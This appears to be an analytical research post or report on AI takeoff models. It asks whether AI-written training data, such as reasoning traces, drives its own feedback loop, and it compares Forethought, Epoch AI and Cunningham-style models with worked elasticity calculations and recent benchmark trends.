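Data also affects the ceiling on software progress, which the paper puts between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI that can fully automate AI research. Part of that estimate comes from comparing AI with people, who learn from poor material and spend little of their time on what matters for their work. Better material alone might make learning 3 to 300 times as efficient, and the paper predicts that AI will assemble it, including demonstrations of superhuman performance. In the simulation, r falls as software approaches the ceiling, so a higher ceiling lets an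 acceleration last longer. But the simulation doesn't use the data that AI writes at one step as an input to the next.

Forethought's simulation gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. Forethought acknowledges that the simulation doesn't model how synthetic data would be generated, but sees no sign that this biases the results in either direction.

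That is reasonable only if gains from data keep rising in step with research effort. If training on traces gave a one-time jump, an r that includes the jump is too high. If a developer can keep improving its data with little further research, the simulation leaves out a source of growth. The direction of the error depends on how much of recent progress came from self-generated data and whether those gains continue.

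Earlier models differ from Forethought's simulation mostly in other ways. As Forethought describes them, Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model also covers hardware research, growing spending on chips and partial automation, while the research supplement to *AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario of rapid takeoff, relies more on estimates of how long human researchers would need to build superhuman AI without AI's help. The simulation gives roughly a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the supplement's median.

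### Models built on computing and experiments

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of how AI automation would affect the whole economy. A planner divides output between consumption, chips, research and other investment. More chips and better software make AI more capable, AI then does more of the economy's work, and part of the extra output pays for further chips and research. Software improves according to

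Ṡ / S = θ · S^(−φ) · I^λ

Here I is the money spent on software research, θ sets how productive that money is, and φ determines whether progress gets harder or easier as software improves. Epoch AI says that GATE ignores the availability and quality of data. It argues that few things predict AI progress as well as computing power adjusted for software, so the omission is a deliberate simplification in a model that already has many parts.

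GATE includes amplification, and lets extra computing per task replace training compute at roughly the rates that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated. But the extra ability lasts only as long as somebody pays for the extra computing. GATE leaves out the step that made AlphaGo Zero's cycle work, in which the amplified answers become training data for the next model. Distillation appears only as a way to make a model cheaper to run. Epoch AI mentions synthetic data generation among the phases of modern training, but GATE counts all training compute the same way, whatever the developer uses it for.

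*Pseudocode for the model*, an undated set of working notes for another takeoff simulation, describes research in more detail. Ten teams choose from a pool of 10,000 possible experiments, each with its own times for design, programming, running and analysis. A team with better research taste compares more candidates before choosing one. Each finished experiment multiplies algorithmic efficiency by some amount, which makes the AI more capable and shortens every stage except running. The notes tentatively combine data efficiency with other algorithmic gains instead of modelling it separately, in which case efficiency can rise only when a team finishes an experiment.

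| Model | What drives progress | Feedback | AI-written data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Total research effort, with chips fixed | AI does software research | Part of software |
| Davidson and colleagues | Software, chip design and chip production | One loop for each | Part of software |
| Forethought | AI labour and a fixed supply of experiments | AI does software research | Part of software; better data also raises the ceiling |
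| Epoch AI | Chips and research spending | Output pays for more of both | No separate effect |
| *Pseudocode for the model* | Completed experiments | AI speeds up each experiment | Combined with algorithmic gains |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Researchers, AI, computing and data | AI does research; output pays for computing and data | A stock that grows with output |

### The condition for acceleration

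Cunningham and colleagues are the only ones in the table who give data a variable of its own. In the loop described in the first section, let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given capability takes half as much training compute. Let Ȧ be the speed at which A rises, and C the capability of AI. Writing ε(Y, X) for the elasticity of Y to X, growth in A speeds up by itself if

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

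ε(Ȧ, A) is the direct effect of past progress on further progress. It combines the help that old discoveries give with the difficulty of finding new ones. The product is the research loop, in which efficiency raises capability and capability speeds up research. The elasticities multiply because each one passes on the effect of the one before.

Suppose ε(Ȧ, A) is 0.4, a 1% rise in A makes AI 2% more capable on some scale, and each 1% of capability speeds up research by 0.35%. A 1% rise in A then raises the amount added each year by 0.4 + 0.35 × 2 = 1.1%, so the growth rate rises. If each 1% of capability sped up research by only 0.25%, the sum would be 0.9 and the growth rate would fall. If the sum were exactly 1, A would grow exponentially at a constant rate.

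In a fuller version, Cunningham and colleagues add the computing used for experiments, the computing used to run AI researchers, and data. Data is an input to capability, so a shortage would weaken the link from efficiency to capability. In the example, if a 1% rise in A made AI only 1.5% more capable because good data was scarce, the sum would fall from 1.1 to about 0.93. A lack of data could stop the acceleration even if AI remained just as useful to researchers.

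Cunningham and colleagues cite some researchers who expect a shortage of good data to hold capability back. Others they cite argue that most algorithmic progress has had the same effect as giving developers more data, in which case data wouldn't be the limit. Cunningham and colleagues add that filtering pre-training data looks like a one-time gain, while post-training data may be easier to expand and to automate, with AI designing future training tasks. This comes close to describing the data loop, but they only discuss it and don't include it in their equations.

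They also distinguish the narrow capability that improves algorithms from the broad capability needed across the wider economy. Narrow capability could accelerate alone, most plausibly in fields such as mathematics and programming, where results are easy to check. One reason they give is a lack of data. Ordinary scaling might be enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms, but not at practical work for which good data is scarce. Training on reasoning traces also works best where results are easy to check, so it might widen this gap.

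### Data that grows with the economy

In the versions so far, the amount of data is either left out or fixed. Cunningham and colleagues then let it grow. More capable AI raises economic output, a larger economy produces and pays for more data, and more data makes AI more capable. Computing power grows by the same route. The self-sustaining condition becomes a sum of several loops that must exceed one, and this part of the sum covers training compute, T, and data, D:

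ε(Y, C) × [ε(C, T) + ε(C, D)]

The formula assumes that a 1% rise in output, Y, brings a 1% rise in the amount of data added each year. If a 1% rise in capability raised output by 0.3%, and 1% more data raised capability by 0.2%, data would contribute 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06, towards the required total of one.

If AI had no effect on output, ε(Y, C) would be zero and data would contribute nothing, even if a laboratory's newest AI wrote every training example for its successor. The takeoff model has no direct link from capability to new data, and the data loop depends on that link.

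Cunningham and colleagues allow Y to mean one company's revenue instead of the whole economy's output. Under that reading, a company that earns more can afford to generate more traces. The formula still doesn't account for a better model writing better traces for the same money. They list separating data quality from quantity and adding a research sector for data as future work.

An appendix already does something similar for inference, giving inference efficiency its own stock and equation, separate from training efficiency. Better inference methods let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers improve both kinds of efficiency. Together, the two loops can pass the threshold even when neither would alone.

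Early evidence suggests this second loop is weak. When METR had AI agents speed up the training of a small language model, the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed.

### How close is the research loop to the threshold?

To compare their condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues combine people, AI and experiments into a single measure of research effort, R, and rearrange the condition for the research loop:

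return to research × ε(R, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort are both assumed to triple each year, so the return is 1. The value of ε(C, A) comes from the relationship between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which 1% more effective compute adds about 0.065 points. This gives an elasticity of 6.5 on the index's scale. AI progress would therefore sustain its own acceleration if one extra index point raised research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

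The actual figure seems lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is roughly 4.

Cunningham and colleagues call this calculation rough. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and research output rises less than researchers' productivity because research also needs experiments. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the benefit of each extra point has probably been rising. They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet accelerating by itself, but could start to soon.

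The 15% threshold is uncertain too. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for AI coding within the company had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If research effort grew fourfold a year while efficiency still tripled, the threshold would rise to about 19%.

The estimate of software progress matters even more. The threefold figure covers only pre-training, and Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold a year for all of training. With that estimate and threefold growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a 9% gain per point would be enough. The return to research is calculated as if all of this faster progress came from research effort, so it matters a great deal how much came from researchers' work and how much from better models writing better data.

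The calibration leaves out the loops that run through the economy, partly because they are slower. Slowness is a good reason to leave out data that accumulates as the economy grows, but not reasoning traces, which a company can start generating as soon as it has trained a new model.

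## How much recent progress comes from self-generated data rather than human invention?

Nobody has published a measurement of how much recent AI progress comes from data that models wrote. Existing estimates cover software progress as a whole, which includes both new methods and better data. The experiments that separate the two use small models and ordinary web text. Better data probably accounts for a large part of software progress, but people still write, choose or pay for much of that data.

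### How researchers estimate software progress

One approach is to compare the training compute of models that reached the same score in different years. If the first model to reach some score took 10²⁵ FLOP and another reached it two years later with 10²³, the required compute fell a hundredfold in two years, or tenfold a year. Few models match closely enough for this, and some pairs give absurd estimates. In a February 2026 review, Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

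The other approach fits a formula to many models at once. A simple version is

score = a + b · log₁₀(training compute) + g · (years since the first model)

If ten times the compute adds b points to a score, and a year of software improvements adds g points with the same compute, then the compute needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of 10^(g/b) each year. For example, if b is 10 and g is 5, it falls by a factor of about 3.2 each year.

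A fit like this assumes that every company's software is equally good on any given date, which is false. Ho concedes that this assumption may have badly distorted the estimate in one of his own papers. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, argues that the true rate could be as low as one-ninth of that estimate.

Ho's review collects estimates by several teams, including Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and Aaron Scher. The oldest estimate in the table comes from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). The ranges are 95% intervals for the first three rows and 80% for the last two.

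| Estimate | Stage of training | Compute saving per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | Mostly pre-training | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 20 times | 2 to 200 |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | All training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

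Differences in the yearly rate compound over time. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and over six years a twofold yearly saving multiplies to 64, a tenfold saving to a million, and a fiftyfold saving to about 16 billion.

The estimates are weakest for post-training, where developers use reasoning traces most. Companies publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to fit a reliable trend. Anthropic once gave a figure of threefold a year, but described it as informal and didn't explain it. By another estimate, the first reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold compute saving on tests such as GPQA and MATH, but that was a single jump and is little help in estimating a yearly rate. Some of the measured saving also comes from leaving out the teacher model's compute, as with DistilBERT, and some may come from developers tuning models to the tests.

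### The case for better data

Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could have produced a millionfold saving between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, because the two models' designs are not different enough. He thinks AI researcher Beren Millidge makes the best argument that data made up most of the difference. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but now use heavily processed, often AI-written text that targets the tasks they care about. Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, has nearly the same architecture as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better.

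Millidge also points to companies' spending on data. Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, had revenue of more than $1 billion as of August 2025. This is good evidence that data matters but weak evidence for the data loop, because much of the money goes to doctors, programmers and other experts who write problems and worked answers, or to people who build the simulated websites and software in which models practise. Even if data explained all software progress, self-generated data might explain only a small part of it.

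Researchers have since used small models to compare the gains from better data and better methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model, starting with GPT-2's, and one public collection of training text. They then trained models with combinations of recipe and text from different years and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a 12.0-fold saving in compute, compared with 3.7-fold for switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe.

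Multiplying the 12-fold saving from the text by the 3.7-fold saving from the recipe gives 44-fold, but switching to the newest of both saved only about 15-fold. The savings overlap on this scale, so crediting data with 12-fold and methods with 3.7-fold is too simple. They overlapped less on the tests' own scale, where adding an effect for the text to an effect for the recipe accounted for 88% of the variation in scores.

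Pre-training V3-Base took about 330,000 times as much compute as the largest budget in this experiment. Careful selection of text may help small models most, because they have little capacity to waste on useless text. Many recipe improvements were meant to keep very large training runs from breaking down, so a small run can't show their value. The researchers also left out post-training and did not test AI-written data. Most of the text collections were different selections from the same archive of web pages. The experiment therefore measures how much people gained by choosing better web pages, not the effect of the data loop.

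Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, arrives at a more even split in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He considers nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the saving might break down like this:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
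|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software tuned to the particular chips and model | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

Excluding hardware, the saving is a hundredfold, and data accounts for slightly less than half of it on a logarithmic scale. These factors are guesses that multiply to the right total, and Byrnes says he has never trained a language model. The breakdown is still useful because it shows that data can play a large role while algorithms also play a real one.

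Byrnes sorts progress into five categories: algorithms, tuning, data, methods that let a model handle longer texts, and changes such as RLVR that he thinks can't be properly expressed as a saving in compute. He puts distillation under data. He is more confident about distillation's effect on running models than on training them, and thinks it is the main reason the compute needed to run a model of a given quality falls about threefold a year.

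### Gains that grow with scale

Software progress can also appear to continue when developers have neither invented anything nor improved their data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. It measured how much compute each needed to reach the same loss (the error in predicting text). The modern Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 6.3 times the LSTM's efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

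When compute rose thirtyfold, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew about fourfold. If that pattern continues, a company that adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then only bought more chips would see that advantage grow every year. Someone estimating software progress might count each year's increase as new progress, even though the company's software hadn't changed.

Gundlach and colleagues find that most of the gain comes from two such changes, the Transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more text. The other changes they tested added little, and their benefit didn't grow with scale. Everything they tested accounts for a 6,930-fold saving between 2012 and 2023. The older estimate of about threefold a year implies 22,000-fold over the same period, which leaves a factor of about three unexplained.

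The study doesn't establish that better data contributed at most a factor of three. One of the coauthors has said that they don't claim data must fill the gap. They measure loss, and better data may improve a model's test scores much more than its loss. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, so it can't show how much reasoning traces contributed. It is more useful for interpreting the older estimates. Ho and colleagues had credited the Transformer with only a sevenfold reduction in compute, about a fifth of nine years' progress, though they warned that this would be too low if the design also made large amounts of compute more useful.

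Scale-dependent gains warrant caution for two reasons. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments up to about 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated the results to 10²³, and nobody knows whether the advantage keeps growing at the same rate that far beyond the data. Also, a commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that the older estimates used models of many sizes from each period. The fit could in principle separate the effect of scale from the effect of time, but it does so poorly because compute has risen so closely with release date.

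Ho concludes that data and scale both matter, and that neither fully explains the estimates. He thinks data better explains the past year or so, when models kept improving although training compute grew little. If he is right, recent gains depend less on additional chips than older ones did. They may or may not depend on people, since a company can buy better data from experts or have its models write it.

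### Why nobody can simply divide the credit

Even if we knew every detail of how a company trained its latest reasoning model, we couldn't say what share of the improvement came from data, because the ingredients only work well together. Without RLVR or something like it, no model would have written long, useful traces. RLVR in turn is useless without problems for the model to attempt, and the model learns only from the traces it writes while attempting them.

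Take a company that has both a new training method and new data, consisting of problems and reasoning traces. It trains four models, one for each combination of old and new, and gets these invented scores:

| | Old data | New problems and traces |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 40 | 50 |
| New method | 45 | 80 |

The total gain is 40 points. If the company adopts the method first, the method adds 5 points and the data then adds 35. If it adopts the data first, the data adds 10 and the method then adds 30. The same four results therefore support crediting the data with either seven eighths of the gain or one quarter, depending on the order of adoption.

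The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, settles this by averaging an ingredient's contribution over every possible order:

method = (5 + 30) / 2 = 17.5 points

data = (35 + 10) / 2 = 22.5 points

These add up to 40, so data gets 56% of the credit. But 25 of the 40 points appear only when method and data are combined, and the Shapley value splits those equally by convention. The 56% also doesn't show what would happen if the company stopped inventing methods. It would still have the new method, so further progress would depend on how much the next batch of data adds to a score of 80, which none of the four results measures.

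The shares even depend on how finely we divide the ingredients. Suppose a 30-point gain requires both a method and data, and neither produces any gain alone. Each gets 15 points of credit. If we instead count the data as two ingredients, problems written by people and traces written by a model, and the gain requires all three, each gets 10 points. The method loses a third of its credit only because we split the data in two.

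Real estimates also depend on how AI-written data is classified. A commenter on Byrnes's essay would count it as an algorithmic improvement, because a better algorithm produces it, and gives AlphaGo Zero as an example. Under that rule, the data loop contributes nothing to "data" however fast it runs, while Byrnes's rule counts its contribution as data even when a new method made the traces useful.

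### An experiment that would help

A company could learn more by varying its training method and its teacher separately. Last year's model and this year's would each write traces for the same problems. The company would filter both sets with the same verifier and keep equal amounts of text from each. It would then train students from the same base model on each set, with last year's method and with this year's, for four combinations in total. Each combination needs several runs, since small differences between students can be luck.

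The most useful comparison is between the two students trained with last year's method. If the student taught by this year's teacher scores six points higher, the gain came from better traces, because the training method was the same. *OpenThoughts* found that the stronger model isn't always the better teacher, so the difference could also be zero or negative.

That comparison is flawed because this year's teacher is stronger partly because of methods people invented since last year. The company would need a third teacher, made by running last year's entire training script for another round using traces from last year's model. Any improvement in that teacher's students would come from the data loop alone. A second extra round would show whether the improvement was growing or shrinking. Training the students would take little compute, but training the third teacher would take much more if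 the old script included a long run of reinforcement learning.

Testing the students only on mathematics and code would make traces look more powerful than they are, so the tests should include work that is hard to check automatically. The company should also report the compute used for each teacher.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a way to track progress. These figures leave out post-training, so comparing them with the finished models' test scores could help separate progress in pre-training from progress in post-training. The comparison could not show how much of the post-training progress came from traces and how much from methods.

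### What the trend in capabilities adds

If self-generated data had a strong compounding effect, overall progress might visibly speed up. The Epoch Capabilities Index did rise faster once reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI first dated the change to April 2024 and estimated that the index rose about 8 points a year before then and 15 after. Its later analysis puts the rate at 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for the frontier since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

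After that jump, the best score rose at a steady rate for almost two years. It went from 136.6 with o1-mini in September 2024 to 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025, or 14.8 points a year, and then to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 14.9 points a year. A loop whose gains grew each round should have made the score rise faster in the second period, unless something else was slowing down.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more formally. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to part of the record and checked how well each predicted the following six months. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best overall on three of four measures, including the index. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But several curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well on individual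 measures, so the test doesn't rule out a gentle acceleration.

The fourth measure was a set of programming tasks in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Progress on it didn't speed up, possibly because developers hadn't trained models for such conditions. Progress did speed up on the other three measures, which concentrate on mathematics and programming, where RLVR works best.

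We would expect a one-time change of slope if reasoning models brought a better way to train, which companies then applied at a steady pace. The change is also compatible with a data loop that matters a great deal. Using Cunningham and colleagues' figure for the index, 15 extra points correspond to about ten times the effective compute, so even a straight line means that effective compute is multiplying by the same factor every year. Staff and chips have grown quickly too. The line would look the same whether self-generated data was offsetting a slowdown elsewhere or contributing little while staff and chips drove most of the progress.

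The newest results cast some doubt on the straight-line trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, beating the record of 169 that GPT-6 Astra set in September. The Epoch AI trend, fitted to releases up to June, gives about 165 for GPT-6 Astra's release date and 168 for Fable 5.2's. Fable 5.2's score is at the top of the 90% range for its date, about 164 to 174. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon matched it, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195*. Epoch AI also changed its scoring method in November, but this moved the stronger models' scores by only about one point on average. Bogaart and colleagues note that AI's contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but that Fable 5.2's score is a single data point.

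High scores may also exaggerate how broadly the models have improved. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

One explanation for the recent rise involves no compounding. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looks at each company's best scores separately. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024. Anthropic's didn't do so until late 2025, and its models have since caught up with OpenAI's. Each company therefore sped up once, and Anthropic may have gained the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning as OpenAI did, about a year later.

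Others credit the AI agents that now write much of Anthropic's code, which would be an example of the research loop. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* cites a METR estimate that AI speeds up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three.

If Anthropic's scores began rising faster only because it adopted reinforcement learning late, they should continue along the new, steeper line. If AI's help with research is responsible, the line should keep getting steeper as the models improve. But better reasoning traces could also make the line keep getting steeper, and only an experiment inside a company could separate their effect from that of faster research.

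## When should a takeoff model give self-generated data its own loop?

Even without such an experiment, we can work out how strong the data loop would have to be to change a forecast. A single term for all software progress works only as long as algorithms and reasoning traces improve together.

### A model with two loops

Cunningham and colleagues let data grow only through the economy. The model below is an illustration that borrows their method but adds a direct path from better AI to better traces. The general test for acceleration when several kinds of progress feed into each other comes from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*

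Suppose capability, C, depends on algorithmic efficiency, A, and on a stock of useful traces, D. A trace is useful if the verifier accepted it and a new model can still learn from it. Staff and chips stay constant, including the chips used to generate traces. Five elasticities then describe the system, and their values here are invented.

| Symbol | Effect of a 1% rise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| s | of A on the yearly addition to A | 0.4% |
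| a | of C on the yearly addition to A | 0.18% |
| b | of A on C | 2% |
| d | of D on C | 0.2% |
| h | of C on the yearly addition to D | 1.5% |

Combining them shows how each stock affects the growth of both. For example, 1% more A makes AI 2% more capable, which raises the yearly addition to D by 2 × 1.5 = 3%.

| | 1% more A | 1% more D |
|---|---|---|
| Addition to A | s + ab = 0.76% | ad = 0.036% |
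| Addition to D | hb = 3% | hd = 0.3% |

These four numbers form a feedback matrix, and growth speeds up if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is above one. Here it is 0.93, so growth slows down. Suppose that A rises by 1% and D by 4.75%. According to the table, the addition to A then rises by 0.93% and the addition to D by 4.42%. Each addition's percentage rise is only 0.93 times that of its stock, so the stocks grow at a falling rate.

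The eigenvalue equals one when

(1 − s − ab)(1 − hd) = ad × hb

When we multiply this out, the terms in ab × hd cancel. If s and hd are each below one, growth therefore speeds up when

ab / (1 − s) + hd > 1

The first term is the research loop and the second is the data loop. In the example they are 0.6 and 0.3, so the total is 0.9. Raising h from 1.5 to 2.5 would make the data loop 0.5 and the total 1.1, so growth would speed up, even though neither loop is strong enough to cause that alone.

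Each term measures how much further improvement an initial improvement causes. If AI becomes 1% more capable, research eventually adds another 0.6% and better traces add another 0.3%. We divide by 1 − s because new algorithms also affect how fast researchers find the next ones.

### What changes if old traces go stale

A trace that taught last year's model something may teach this year's model nothing. In that case useful traces don't pile up, and D simply tracks the capability of the newest model, in proportion to Cʰ. Capability is then proportional to Aᵇ × Cʰᵈ, which we can solve for C:

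C is proportional to A^(b / (1 − hd))

With the values in the table, 1% more A makes AI 2.86% more capable instead of 2%, because the traces also improve. Growth speeds up if s + ab / (1 − hd) exceeds one, which rearranges to the same threshold as before.

Whether old traces stay useful affects only how quickly a better model increases the useful supply. Suppose a company's stock of traces grows by 10% a month, and a better model then raises every month's addition by 20%. If old traces stay useful, after one month the stock is about 2% larger than it would otherwise have been. After a year it is 14% larger, and the increase slowly approaches 20%. If only new traces matter, the useful supply is 20% larger immediately.

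### How strong would the data loop have to be?

In Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by about 9%, and about 15% would be enough for acceleration. The research loop therefore has 9/15, or 0.6, of the strength required, so adding a data loop stronger than 0.4 on the same scale would produce acceleration.

Suppose this year's model scores 10 points higher than last year's. For the value to be 0.4, training on this year's traces would have to make the next model score 4 points higher than training on last year's traces would, with the same compute used to write each set.

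In repeated self-training, where nobody changes the method, hd is roughly each round's gain divided by the previous round's gain, so if each round gains half as much as the last, hd is 0.5. In the Gemma 2B experiment, the second round gained a third as much as the first, and the third round a quarter as much as the second. Those gains are in points on a school mathematics test, so they can't be used to set hd for a frontier company, but they show what kind of result could be.

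### Counting the same progress twice

The research loop's 0.6 already includes gains from data, because it was calibrated by attributing every saving in training compute to research. Adding a data loop to that 0.6 therefore counts the same gains twice. If 30% of the saving came from AI-written data, research caused only 70% of the measured progress, and the research loop falls from 0.6 to 0.42. The data loop would then have to exceed 0.58, rather than 0.4, to bring the total above 1.

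If growth has been steady, or if traces go stale quickly, the strength of the data loop, hd, also can't be larger than the share of all capability growth that came from AI-written data. It may well be smaller, because some of the growth in traces came from extra chips and staff rather than better models.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If software progress was threefold a year, it accounted for about 42% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Thirty per cent of that 42% is about 13%, so the data loop would be at most 0.13 and the two loops together at most 0.55. The table repeats the calculation for other shares, and for the estimate of tenfold progress a year across all of training.

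| Software progress per year | Share from AI-written data | Research loop | Data loop, at most | Total, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | none | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 3 times | 30% | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| 3 times | 50% | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 10 times | none | 1.26 | 0 | 1.26 |
| 10 times | 30% | 0.88 | 0.18 | 1.06 |
| 10 times | 50% | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.93 |

With threefold progress, the total stays well below one in every row. With tenfold progress, AI progress is already past the threshold of one if research caused all of it, but not if half came from AI-written data.

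These limits depend on their assumptions. If training compute hardly grew, as Ho thinks was the case over the past year or so, software accounts for nearly all the growth in capability. The data loop in the last row could then be as strong as 0.5, which would bring the total to 1.13. The limit may also be too low if traces accumulate and their growth has only recently accelerated. Still, the table shows that a forecaster can't trust a result near the threshold without settling the attribution question.

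### When one term is enough

If the elasticities stay constant, a model with one term can make the same predictions as a model with two. When traces go stale, the data loop only increases the effect of algorithms on capability, from 2% to 2.86% in the example. A researcher who measures that larger effect has already included the data loop, even without knowing it exists. When traces accumulate, the two stocks eventually grow in a fixed proportion, so tracking one is enough.

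A second term also needs two more numbers, h and d, which nobody has measured at a frontier company. We can't estimate them from past trends, because algorithms and traces improved over the same period. For a forecast of the next year or two, extrapolating a single well-measured trend may be more reliable than guessing h and d.

A fast but weak data loop is particularly easy to absorb into a single term. If hd is 0.3 and each round takes a month, then after a research advance worth 10 points, the data loop adds 3 points, then 0.9, then 0.27. Those three months are about as long as it takes to train a new leading model, and by the end of them the loop has added 97% of its eventual total. It therefore acts as a fixed 43% bonus on each research advance.

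The bonus depends on an initial advance. If the company stopped all research after gaining those 10 points, the data loop would add another 4.3 points and then run out. A one-term model would predict no further progress, so it would slightly underestimate progress during the pause.

### When the loops come apart

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) is a precedent for splitting a loop that earlier models treated as one. It separates the share of research tasks that AI can perform from the amount of research it produces per unit of computing on those tasks. In the usual model, which has only one kind of improvement, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper calls this implausible. A single term for software has a similar flaw if it lets enough easy traces replace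 a new method.

Research relies heavily on chips to run experiments, and the data loop needs chips to write and check traces. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists limits on computing and limits on data as separate reasons software progress might slow.

Suppose a company has 8,000 chips for experiments and 1,000 for writing traces, and moves 1,000 from experiments to traces. With the median values in Forethought's simulation, the move slows research by about 4%. It also doubles the supply of new traces, and with d at 0.2, a doubled stock eventually makes AI 15% more capable. A model without a data term would include the slowdown but omit this gain in capability.

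**Speed.** In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) defines a feedback loop's generation time as the time it takes to go round once. It can be decades for a new way of making chips, months for a better pre-training method, or seconds for better scaffolding (the software around a model). Ord expects the shortest loops to soon stop producing gains if nothing else changes, because each improves only a small part of what makes AI good at research. For example, an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffolding may find some improvements, but its underlying model stays the same.

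The speed of each round matters most if the data loop is strong enough to sustain itself. If each round gained 10% more than the last, the gain per round would be 3.1 times as large after a year of monthly rounds, but only 1.5 times as large after a year of quarterly rounds. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the delay likewise affects how fast improvements amplify, but not whether they do. Doing more research in parallel speeds up the amplification to a point, beyond which only a shorter cycle does.

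Generation time also rules out an explosion to infinity. In Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' simulation, which treats feedback as continuous, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI takes over all software research and 5% of research in other sectors. Ord shows that if every round of the loop takes at least some minimum time, capability can't become infinite by any fixed date, however much each round adds. A round of self-training always takes some time, so capability stays finite even if the total is above one, though growth accelerates for as long as the elasticities last.

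**Skills.** The two loops add up only if the skills that traces improve are also the skills that research needs. If training on traces improved contest mathematics and nothing else, a better data loop wouldn't help researchers, and each loop would have to exceed one by itself. Let m be the fraction of the traces' benefit that carries over to research. Writing R for the research loop and L for the data loop, growth speeds up if

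m × R × L > (1 − R)(1 − L)

With R at 0.6 and L at 0.5, m has to exceed two thirds. Programming favours a high m because it is easy to check and useful for research, but choosing which experiment is worth running favours a low m because it is hard to check. Using a one-term model requires assuming that everything carries over.

Ord argues that even if effective compute, a common measure of AI progress, became unlimited, AI might not surpass people at everything, because performance may level off where there are no verifiable rewards. In that case, a correct forecast of software progress could still lead to a wrong forecast of general capability.

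Traces can pass between companies even when methods stay secret. *Recursive Criticality* applies an eigenvalue test to several developers at once and finds that they can be past the threshold together even when each is below it alone. For example, if two companies each have loops with a total strength of 0.8, and each gets another 0.3 from the other's improvements, together they reach 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1.

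The transfer has to go both ways, though. If one company distils the other's models and gives nothing back, the follower catches up but the leader improves no faster, so the combined figure remains 0.8.

### Growth spurts

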